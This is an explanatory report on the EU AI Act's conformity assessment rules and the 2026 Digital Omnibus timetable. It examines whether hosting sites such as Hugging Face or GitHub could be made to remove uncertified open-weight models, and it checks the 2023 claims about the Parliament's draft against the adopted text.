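# The EU AI Act's certification requirements and whether they could restrict the hosting of uncertified open-source models

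## The Act, open models and the sites that host them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages until August 2028. Like European product-safety law, it requires a company to make sure its product meets set requirements before supplying it, and lets authorities act against products that do not. For applications in the Act's high-risk class, the company must also carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure that shows whether the application meets the requirements. Certification here means conformity assessment and its results, such as a certificate or the CE marking.

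Developers distribute much of today's AI by uploading files to public websites, where anyone can download them, usually for free. More than half of the foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) commercially available in 2025 were released this way, according to *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an OECD publication. Whether the Act could stop these websites from hosting uncertified models depends partly on how the technology works and partly on several points of law.

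### Weights, downloads and inference services

An AI model is a trained network. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. After training, the model is in practice one or more files containing those numbers. Running the model on a new input is called inference. Anyone with the weights, standard software and powerful enough hardware can do it without the developer's help.

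Most people who use AI never handle the weights. They use an inference service, which runs a model on its own computers and gives or sells access to the outputs. Access is through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, places forms of access on a scale. Midjourney v7, an image generator, is available only through its maker's application. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which means their weights can be downloaded. BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, also includes the training data and code, though its licence restricts some uses.

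The developer's control changes along this scale. The operator of an inference service can monitor use, refuse requests, correct a fault for every customer at once, or switch the model off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer loses these controls by releasing the weights. The developer can no longer see who runs the model or for what. Users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. Corrections reach only those who choose to install them. A developer who keeps the weights closed can still release them later, but cannot withdraw them after release.

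The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, as Tse and colleagues point out. People without these can still use such a model through a company that has downloaded the weights and runs them for customers. If a website deletes its copy of the weights, a company that already has them can still run the model.

Most developers of downloadable models publish the weights but not the training code or data, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licence terms. People often call all downloadable models "open source", though the label usually overstates how open they are. The Act has its own test, based on the licence and the information that the developer publishes. "Open-source model" here means an open-weight model that passes this test. Passing exempts the developer from some of the Act's documentation duties, but open-weight models that fail are just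 as easy to download.

### What a hosting site stores

A hosting site stores models that other people have uploaded and offers them for download. Hugging Face is the largest. Others include GitHub, which mainly stores software code, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted 3,030,698 public model repositories on Hugging Face created up to 2 September 2026. A repository is a folder that holds a model's files and a log of every change. It can also hold discussion threads and a "card" that describes the model. One model may appear in several repositories, in different sizes or formats, so the figure is not a count of distinct models.

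Uploaders normally use the card to explain what a model is for. The researchers found cards in about two thirds of the model repositories, so the site may have no description from the uploader for roughly a million repositories.

Hugging Face also held about 1.03 million dataset repositories and 1.46 million Spaces, which are small applications or demonstrations, built on one or more models, that visitors can try in a browser. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that some Spaces may count as AI systems under the Act because they take a user's input and return text, images or predictions. The same website can therefore offer both bare models and working applications, and the Act has different rules for the two.

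### Models, systems and the Act's classes of risk

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (European Commission, *Article 3*). A model is a component of such a system. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems (quoted in European Commission, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

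Most of the Act concerns systems, and it sorts them by the risk of the use that someone makes of them.

- Some practices are prohibited outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the newest, systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- High-risk systems are lawful but must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A system enters this class in one of two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or itself such a product (Annex I of the Act lists the laws concerned), or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment and education.
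- Certain other systems carry transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect.
- Everything else carries no specific obligations of this kind. An estimate from the time when the Commission was preparing its proposal put the share of such systems at 85%.

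The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from this classification. These models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. Their providers have duties mainly concerning documentation, copyright and training data. Providers of the most capable models, called systemic-risk models, have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

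Two further definitions determine who has these duties and when they begin. The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's text of the definition covers supply free of charge, so a free download can count. The Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models lists downloads, APIs and cloud services as ways of placing a model on the market, and applies the same rule to companies outside the EU that supply models there.

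Suppose a company uploads an open-weight language model to Hugging Face. The model can translate, summarise and answer questions, so it is a general-purpose model, and the company is its provider. A software firm then downloads the weights. It adds a page where recruiters can submit job applications, instructions that tell the model which qualifications to look for, and code that turns the model's replies into a ranked list of candidates. It sells the resulting tool to employers under its own brand. The tool is an AI system, and the software firm is its provider. The European Commission gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the firm will have to put the tool through a conformity assessment once the high-risk duties apply.

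Another firm might use the same weights in a customer-service chatbot, where its main duty would be to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. A third might build a spam filter and have no comparable duty. The file on Hugging Face is identical in all three cases, so neither the site nor anyone who inspects the file can tell which of these systems it will be used in.

### The timetable as amended in 2026

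The Act's duties take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the European Union changed the schedule with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the Omnibus). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun for Annex III uses. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and added new prohibitions, but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original schedule.

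| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; transparency duties for chatbots, generated content and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
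| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I |

For a year, until 2 August 2026, providers of general-purpose models thus had duties that the Commission could not enforce. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand documents and access to a model, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The firm also reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, as opposed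 to models.

Older models have more time to comply. For instance, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so if DeepSeek was supplying it on the EU market before August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027.

The new prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2026 had until the same day to begin marking their output.

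The high-risk duties are still a year away, so in December 2026 the Act does not yet require anyone to carry out a conformity assessment. Even when the duties begin, many existing systems will be exempt. Under the transitional rule that the European Union adopted in the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers can keep supplying copies of the unchanged system without certification. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they have not changed.

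### The argument in five premises

The argument that the Act could keep uncertified open models off hosting sites has five premises:

1. Open models need certification.
2. A hosting site is answerable for models that lack it.
3. Officials can order the removal of such models.
4. Removal limits the use of the models.
5. A rule that made certification a condition of hosting would be justified.

It is doubtful that open-source models need certification at all, because the Act defines conformity assessment by reference to high-risk systems. Either a file of weights alone would have to count as such a system, or some duty on models would have to amount to certification in practice. Even if a model did need certification, its provider might be the only party responsible for the lack of it. Among the Act's other roles, the distributor seems closest to a hosting site, but the Act defines a distributor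 as someone in the supply chain who makes an AI system available on the EU market, and that definition does not mention models. Hosting sites also come under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which governs the duties and liability of online intermediaries.

Officials might still be able to order the removal of a model that never needed a certificate if it breaches another rule. An order addressed to a provider may or may not bind the website that stores the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when GitHub or Hugging Face removes a model, copies become harder to find, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It also notes that motivated people can still get the model if anyone has saved it or uploaded it elsewhere. Removal therefore limits use only to a degree, which probably differs between a little-known model and a famous one.

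Whether such a rule would be justified is a policy question that current law does not settle. Readers who agree on when, if ever, the Act requires a certificate for open models could still disagree about whether it should. The following sections start with an early version of the claim, from 2023, and then examine the premises one by one.

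## The 2023 claim that the Act would outlaw unlicensed models

The idea that the Act could punish websites for hosting uncertified models gained attention in May 2023, when the Act was still a draft and an article on technomancers.ai circulated widely. *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* claimed that the European Parliament's version would ban American companies such as OpenAI and Google from offering generative models in Europe through an API. It also claimed that the Act would penalise American open-source developers, and sites such as GitHub, if "unlicensed" generative models became available in Europe. The law the EU adopted in 2024 differs from that draft.

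### The Parliament's draft

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the member states' governments agreed their own amendments in the Council in late 2022. On 11 May 2023, two parliamentary committees approved the text that the article attacked. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. The Parliament still had to agree a final text with the Council and the Commission.

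The Commission's proposal focused on AI systems and their uses. The Parliament added duties for providers of "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), a post on a law firm's blog, called this addition perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The final Act's category of general-purpose models is a close successor to foundation models.

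The new duties were in Article 28b, which is printed in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). Before releasing a foundation model, its provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks for bias;
- test the model for qualities such as predictability and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved;
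- limit the model's energy use and make it measurable;
- write technical documentation for companies that build on the model, and keep it for ten years;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in a public EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

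The draft also exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, in Article 2(5e), unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited system or a system with transparency duties. The exemption excluded foundation models, and Article 28b applied expressly to models under open-source licences. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?*, which the European think tank Open Future published on the day of the committee vote in 2023, shows that both provisions were already in the committee text.

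### The article's claims, one by one

The table compares the article's main claims with the text that the European Parliament adopted in June. A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally.

| Claim in the article | The Parliament's text |
|---|---|
| The Act reaches developers outside Europe. | Largely right. Article 2 covered foreign providers and deployers if the system's output was intended for use in the EU. |
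| Open-source foundation models have no exemption. | Right. Article 2(5e) excluded them. |
| Developers must register foundation models and disclose data sources, computing power, benchmarks and test results. | Right about the contents. Registration did not involve an official decision on the model. |
| The risks to be tested for are vague, such as risks to democracy. | A fair criticism. Article 28b named these risks without defining them. |
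| Governments will arrange expensive third-party tests. | Wrong for foundation models, whose providers ran their own assessments. |
| Each use of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning, requires recertification. | Wrong for foundation models. Reassessment after major changes applied to high-risk systems. |
| API access is "essentially banned", because anyone who finds a new use must certify it and the original provider must hand over confidential information. | Wrong as a general rule. These duties arose when someone turned a system into a high-risk one or built the model into one, and the draft protected trade secrets. |
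| Deployers need a permit before launch, except small EU businesses. | Wrong. Deployers of high-risk systems had to assess the effects on fundamental rights themselves. Small businesses were excused only from notifying and consulting others. |
| Third parties can sue to force regulators to impose fines. | Partly right. People could complain to a regulator, and go to court if it did not handle the complaint. |
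| Fines run from 2% to 4% of worldwide revenue, or up to €20 million for individuals. | Too high for foundation models, where the limit was €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever was higher. |
| Research and clean-energy systems are exempt. | Partly right. Research before release was exempt, but testing in real-world conditions was not. For climate projects, Article 54 relaxed rules on reusing personal data in supervised trials. |
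| GitHub is liable for hosting an unlicensed model. | The duties in Article 28b fell on the model's provider. |

The author was right about the worldwide reach and the missing exemption, the two points that mattered most to open-source developers. But the Commission's 2021 proposal already covered foreign providers whenever people used their systems' output in the EU. The Parliament narrowed this to output intended for use there.

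Critics with more expertise shared some of the author's worries. Open Future doubted that the open-source exemption covered much beyond components that do nothing on their own. It also predicted that all but the largest companies would find the duties in Article 28b very difficult to meet, and counted the word "appropriate" six times in that article.

Most of the author's errors came from applying the rules for high-risk systems to foundation models. The mistake was easy to make because the 144-page text dealt with both, but the European Parliament had written in one recital that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". In another, it noted that expertise in conformity assessment was lacking for such models and that methods for outside audits were still being developed. Members of the Parliament seem to have considered certifying models and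 judged it premature. Even for high-risk systems, the draft let most providers outside product-safety law carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The main exceptions were certain biometric systems, which had to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated for that purpose.

The other error was to treat registration as a licence. Under a licensing scheme, an official examines an application and can refuse it. The draft only required the provider to enter information in a database, and nobody had to approve the entry before release. The entry had to include the provider's name and address, the model's name, data sources, capabilities and known risks, the computing power and time used in training, and test results.

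The word "unlicensed" was partly accurate, though. Article 28b made compliance a condition of release, so a provider would have broken the law by publishing a foundation model without registering it or without a quality management system. A volunteer group that could not meet these duties could not have lawfully released its model, even though no official had refused permission.

### GitHub's position under the draft

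*EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* could be right about GitHub only if the draft made a website answerable for other people's models. A summary at the top of one repost says that platforms are liable "as importers". The draft did require importers to make sure, before supplying a product, that the provider had carried out the conformity assessment, and it required distributors to verify the CE marking. But Articles 26 and 27 imposed these duties only for high-risk AI systems. A foundation model needed neither an assessment nor a marking, so there would have been nothing to check. In addition, Article 2 covered importers and distributors only if they were established or located in the EU. The worldwide reach that the author described applied to providers and deployers.

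Two recitals also favoured hosting sites. Recital 12 did not change the EU's existing rules on the liability of online intermediaries. Under Recital 12b, making free and open-source AI components available on open repositories did not count as "placing on the market", the step that triggers most of a provider's duties.

Recital 12b was hard to reconcile with Article 28b, which applied to foundation models under any licence. Open Future concluded that developers who published an open foundation model on a repository could not tell whether they had to comply. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised the same problem in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*. It pointed out that the protection was only in the recitals, while the binding articles excluded models from the open-source exemption. Recitals help courts interpret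 a law but cannot override its articles, so cautious developers would have had to assume that the duties applied to them. This uncertainty concerned only the developers who upload models, because under either reading Article 28b imposed no duty on the sites that store them.

The Act could still have affected a hosting site indirectly. The European Parliament extended the EU's general regulation on market surveillance to foundation models, which would have let national authorities act against a model that broke the rules. An authority might then have tried to have the model taken down. This is a weaker claim than the author's, because the site would not have been at fault for hosting the model in the first place.

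GitHub and Hugging Face did not adopt the author's reading. In July 2023 they signed EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a detailed critique of the draft, together with four other organisations. They described Recitals 12a to 12c as helpful, and their objections concerned the burden on developers. They had also considered hosts, since they noted with approval that proposals for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would not treat public repositories as distributors. If they had believed that the AI draft made them liable for every unregistered model, they would have had a strong reason to say so.

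### What the coalition asked for

The other signatories were Creative Commons, which writes standard licences for sharing creative work; EleutherAI and LAION, non-profits that release open models and datasets; and Open Future. Several had already lobbied the Parliament. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the statement that launched the paper, mentions an earlier proposal for a tailored exemption, a speech in Brussels by the company's chief executive and a joint letter in the spring. GitHub was mainly concerned that the Act might regulate open-source projects as if they were commercial products or finished AI systems.

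The coalition accepted that foundation models needed some regulation. Hugging Face then hosted more than 250,000 models, and by the coalition's estimate several hundred open models met the draft's definition of a foundation model. Its objection was that Article 28b assumed a company with full control over development. EleutherAI and its partners gave four examples:

- A quality management system usually presupposes a final product and staff who know the law, and a typical volunteer project has neither.
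- The duty to involve independent experts could mean paying for outside auditors, although anyone can already examine an open model.
- Many projects train on borrowed computers, where only the owner can measure energy use accurately.
- It was unclear who would keep documents for ten years when a project had no legal existence. EleutherAI itself had been an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years.

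The paper called for a definition of "AI component", a clear rule that sharing components on public repositories does not bring developers under the Act, an AI Office that works with the open-source community, a research exemption that allows limited real-world testing, and duties for foundation models in proportion to their use and impact.

For the last of these, the coalition proposed two tiers. All foundation models on the market or in service would be subject to requirements on risk assessment, data governance and technical documentation, and generative models would keep their additional requirements. The rest of Article 28b, including the quality management system and registration, would apply only to models deployed commercially or exceeding a threshold that the AI Office would set and review.

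### What changed in the final text

The coalition got most of what it wanted on the two tiers, since the 2024 Act reserves its heavier duties for systemic-risk models. The Act does not generally require providers to register models in the EU database or to run the quality management system that Article 28b required. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission instead. The final text also exempts open-source models below the systemic-risk class from some documentation duties, although the coalition had been willing to accept documentation duties for all models.

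The results on governance and research were mixed. The European Union created an AI Office, but as part of the Commission, while the Parliament had wanted an independent body with its own legal personality. The Act also set up an advisory forum that includes start-ups, academics and civil society. The negotiators kept the sentence that excludes real-world testing from the research exemption, but they added a separate exemption, proposed by the Council, for systems and models that serve only scientific research.

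"AI component" still has no entry among the Act's definitions, though Recital 103 explains that the term covers software and data, including general-purpose models.

The final Act gave the coalition less on public repositories than the Parliament's draft had offered. Recital 12b of the draft stated that sharing open-source components on a repository did not place them on the market. Recital 103 of the final Act provides only that such sharing is not in itself a way of making money, which matters for the open-source exemptions but does not settle whether the model is on the market. Because the Commission counts downloads as a way of placing a model on the market, a company that uploads an open general-purpose model can have a provider's duties even if it charges nothing.

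## What the Act certifies: conformity assessment of high-risk systems

The Act will require certification for some open-source applications, whatever their licence. The first premise of the argument therefore holds for some of what hosting sites store, and how much depends on which applications are high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, shows that Article 3 links conformity assessment to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. A system outside the high-risk class doesn't have to meet these requirements, so it doesn't need certification.

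### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be classed as high-risk because of its connection to a regulated product or because of a sensitive use. Under Article 6, a product connection counts only if the law for that sector requires a third party to assess the product. For instance, software that analyses medical scans can qualify if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment before sale.

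Annex I lists the sector laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves the requirements to sector law. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B. It also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

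The other route is the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. Its entry on employment, for example, covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

A system on this list is still not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also meet one of four conditions:

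- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, can never qualify for these exceptions. A provider who relies on an exception must document the reasoning and enter the system in an EU database.

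In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, with many examples from recruitment. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises several of them. A tool that checks a job advert for discriminatory wording is not high-risk. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person may fall under an exception, but one that decides which qualifications to require is high-risk. A tool that ranks candidates is also high-risk if its scores are the main input for the decision. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so keeping a person in the process does not change the classification.

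### Why intended purpose decides

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, not its capability. Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, as specified in the instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documentation. A simple AI program sold for marking exams is therefore high-risk, while a powerful chatbot that its provider offers only for customer service is not, even though it could probably mark school essays.

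Classifying systems by intended use is practical because the same weights can go into a recruitment tool or a spam filter. But it also gives providers a reason to be vague about that use. A company could describe its product as a general assistant and leave customers to discover that it ranks job applicants.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close this gap. If a provider describes a system as suitable for many settings and tasks without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other material promoted the excluded use. For example, if a company's terms of service forbid using its assistant for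 recruitment, but its website shows a manager shortlisting applicants with it, the Commission would regard the assistant as high-risk.

A court might not accept this reading. The Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", whereas the Commission would infer the provider's intention partly from what is foreseeable. DLA Piper (2026) starts from the different position that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and so may take on the provider's duties. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what the provider intends. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would run until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines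 by the end of the year.

The draft covers only AI systems, which matters for open models. The European Commission states that software must meet the definition of an AI system before it can be classified as high-risk. Describing a file of weights as suitable for any purpose therefore does not make it a high-risk system.

A developer who uploads a complete general-purpose assistant, with its interface, has more reason to worry. The Commission expects any limits on use to be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials, yet open-source licences conventionally allow every use. The developer could rule out high-risk uses in the instructions or the model card, but it is unclear whether the Commission would accept this if the licence permitted them.

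Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. An employer would do this by adapting a customer-service chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

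### Requirements and documentation

Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must make sure that it meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. How they apply depends on the system's intended purpose and on the state of the art. The provider has to:

- identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance;
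- use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and keep it up to date;
- make the system record events automatically in logs;
- supply instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks;
- design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it;
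- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Several of these requirements make sense only for a finished application. For example, an assessor could not judge from a file of weights whether people can oversee a recruitment tool, because that depends on what the tool's screen shows them and whether they can reject its ranking.

The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. The procedures must set out the responsibilities of management and staff. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies comply with parts of this duty in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked companies.

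The technical documentation is the main evidence in the assessment. Annex IV requires it to explain how the system works, what its limits are, how the provider developed and tested it, and where the training data came from. The provider must also describe any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how it used or modified them. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system's release.

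### Self-assessment and notified bodies

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, without an outside body, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider first checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation.

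| Area in Annex III | Examples of high-risk uses | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards and chooses internal control |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in electricity or water supply | The provider |
| Education | Admissions, marking, monitoring of exams | The provider |
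| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal | The provider |
| Essential services | Credit scoring, public benefits, emergency calls | The provider |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | The provider |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum applications | The provider |
| Justice and elections | Helping judges apply the law, influencing votes | The provider |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas through a delegated act, which amends details of the law without a full legislative procedure.

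Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where necessary. It can demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. If nothing else is sufficient, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. Otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits.

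For products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the sector's law, and the Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that adding a high-risk AI system to a product does not remove this option, but manufacturers can use it only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

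### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, stating that the system complies with the Act and taking responsibility for its compliance. The provider then adds the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark easily accessible through the interface. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the mark. Distributors must check for the CE marking before supplying a high-risk system, but whether a hosting site is a distributor is a separate question.

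For every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure, the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database before release. The entry includes the system's intended purpose, the declaration of conformity and a copy of any certificate.

Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years, and those for Annex I systems up to five. Notified bodies can renew a certificate after reassessing the system, and suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer complies.

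A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider described in advance do not count, so a system can continue to learn after release within limits that the provider has already assessed. Anyone else who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system.

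For a recruitment tool, then, certification consists of documents that the provider produces about its own product. No notified body issues a certificate, and no official approves the tool before it goes on sale. An "uncertified" recruitment tool would be one whose provider had not carried out or documented the assessment. Placing such a tool on the market would still break the law, because the provider must complete the assessment first.

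### Late standards and the postponement

Phrases such as "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy leave a lot to judgement. Harmonised standards are supposed to make these phrases concrete. European standardisation organisations write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and the EU's Official Journal lists the references to them. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission can adopt "common specifications" with the same effect if the standards are late or inadequate.

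The standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them must work out its own solutions, describe them in detail and be ready to defend them.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties because of delays in standards, common specifications and other guidance, and in setting up supervisory authorities and the member states' framework for conformity assessment. Keeping the original date of August 2026 would have raised compliance costs, which the legislators considered unjustified.

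The problem was probably worst for biometric systems. Without standards or common specifications, their providers cannot choose internal control and must use a notified body designated under the Act. If there were no suitable bodies either, a provider might have had no ordinary way to release a new system lawfully. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems could still have assessed themselves, though with little guidance on what was sufficient.

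The Omnibus also makes designation easier to obtain. An organisation that applies for designation under both the Act and a law in Section A can submit a single application if that law provides for one. Bodies already approved under Section A laws may, on certain conditions, assess AI in the products those laws cover, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

The duties will begin on the new dates even if the standards are late again, unless the European Union changes the law a second time.

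The postponement covers the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems, set requirements for them and impose duties on providers. The section on assessment procedures, certificates and registration formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. It seems to have little effect on its own, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply.

### The Commission's role before release

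A new rule in the Omnibus comes closer to official approval by making the AI Office responsible for assessing some high-risk systems before release. It applies to those that need third-party assessment and that the AI Office supervises. The Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Notified bodies will carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf, and providers will pay them directly.

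The rule probably affects few systems. The AI Office's remit over systems that companies build on their own models excludes products regulated under Annex I, and within Annex III only biometric systems can need a notified body. If Google built an emotion-recognition service on its Gemini model, the service might need an assessment under this rule. Google could itself assess a recruitment service built on Gemini. Neither assessment would be a condition for releasing Gemini.

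### Open-source high-risk systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The exemption also does not cover prohibited systems or those with transparency duties.

The exemption therefore does not spare any system from certification. An open-source spam filter benefits from it, but would not need a conformity assessment under any licence. An open-source recruitment tool on the EU market needs the same assessment as a commercial one. Both tools pose the same risk of unfairly rejecting job applicants, so there is a good case for treating them alike.

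Hobby projects are harder to classify. "Placing on the market" covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, so a student who publishes a recruitment tool for fun may not have placed it on the market. But the definition of "putting into service" has no commercial condition. It means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will first use it or for one's own use. A student who gave the tool directly to an employer might therefore have a provider's duties. It is less clear whether the student would have those duties if an employer they had never met downloaded the tool from a public repository.

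### The CV-ranking example

In the earlier example, a company uploads an open-weight language model to Hugging Face, and a software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company that publishes the model does not need a conformity assessment, now or after December 2027, because the model on its own is not an AI system and nobody has given it a recruitment purpose. The company has other duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, which have applied to newly released models since August 2025.

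From 2 December 2027, the company may also have to help firms that build high-risk systems on its model. Article 25(4) requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It is hard to see how the duty will work when thousands of strangers can download a model without contacting its developer. Standard terms published with the model might be one solution.

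Now suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model on past hiring decisions and publishes the result as a ready-to-use CV-ranking tool, with an interface and instructions for recruiters. This tool is an AI system with a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking tools among its high-risk examples, and McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the draft guidelines cover freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. The exceptions are unlikely to apply, because ranking people by job suitability almost certainly involves profiling them.

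A developer that publishes the tool in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, is the provider. If the tool is first released on or after 2 December 2027, the developer must meet all the requirements and carry out the internal assessment before uploading anything. The developer must also sign the declaration, add the CE marking and register the tool. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These are heavy demands for a small open-source project, even with the simplified forms.

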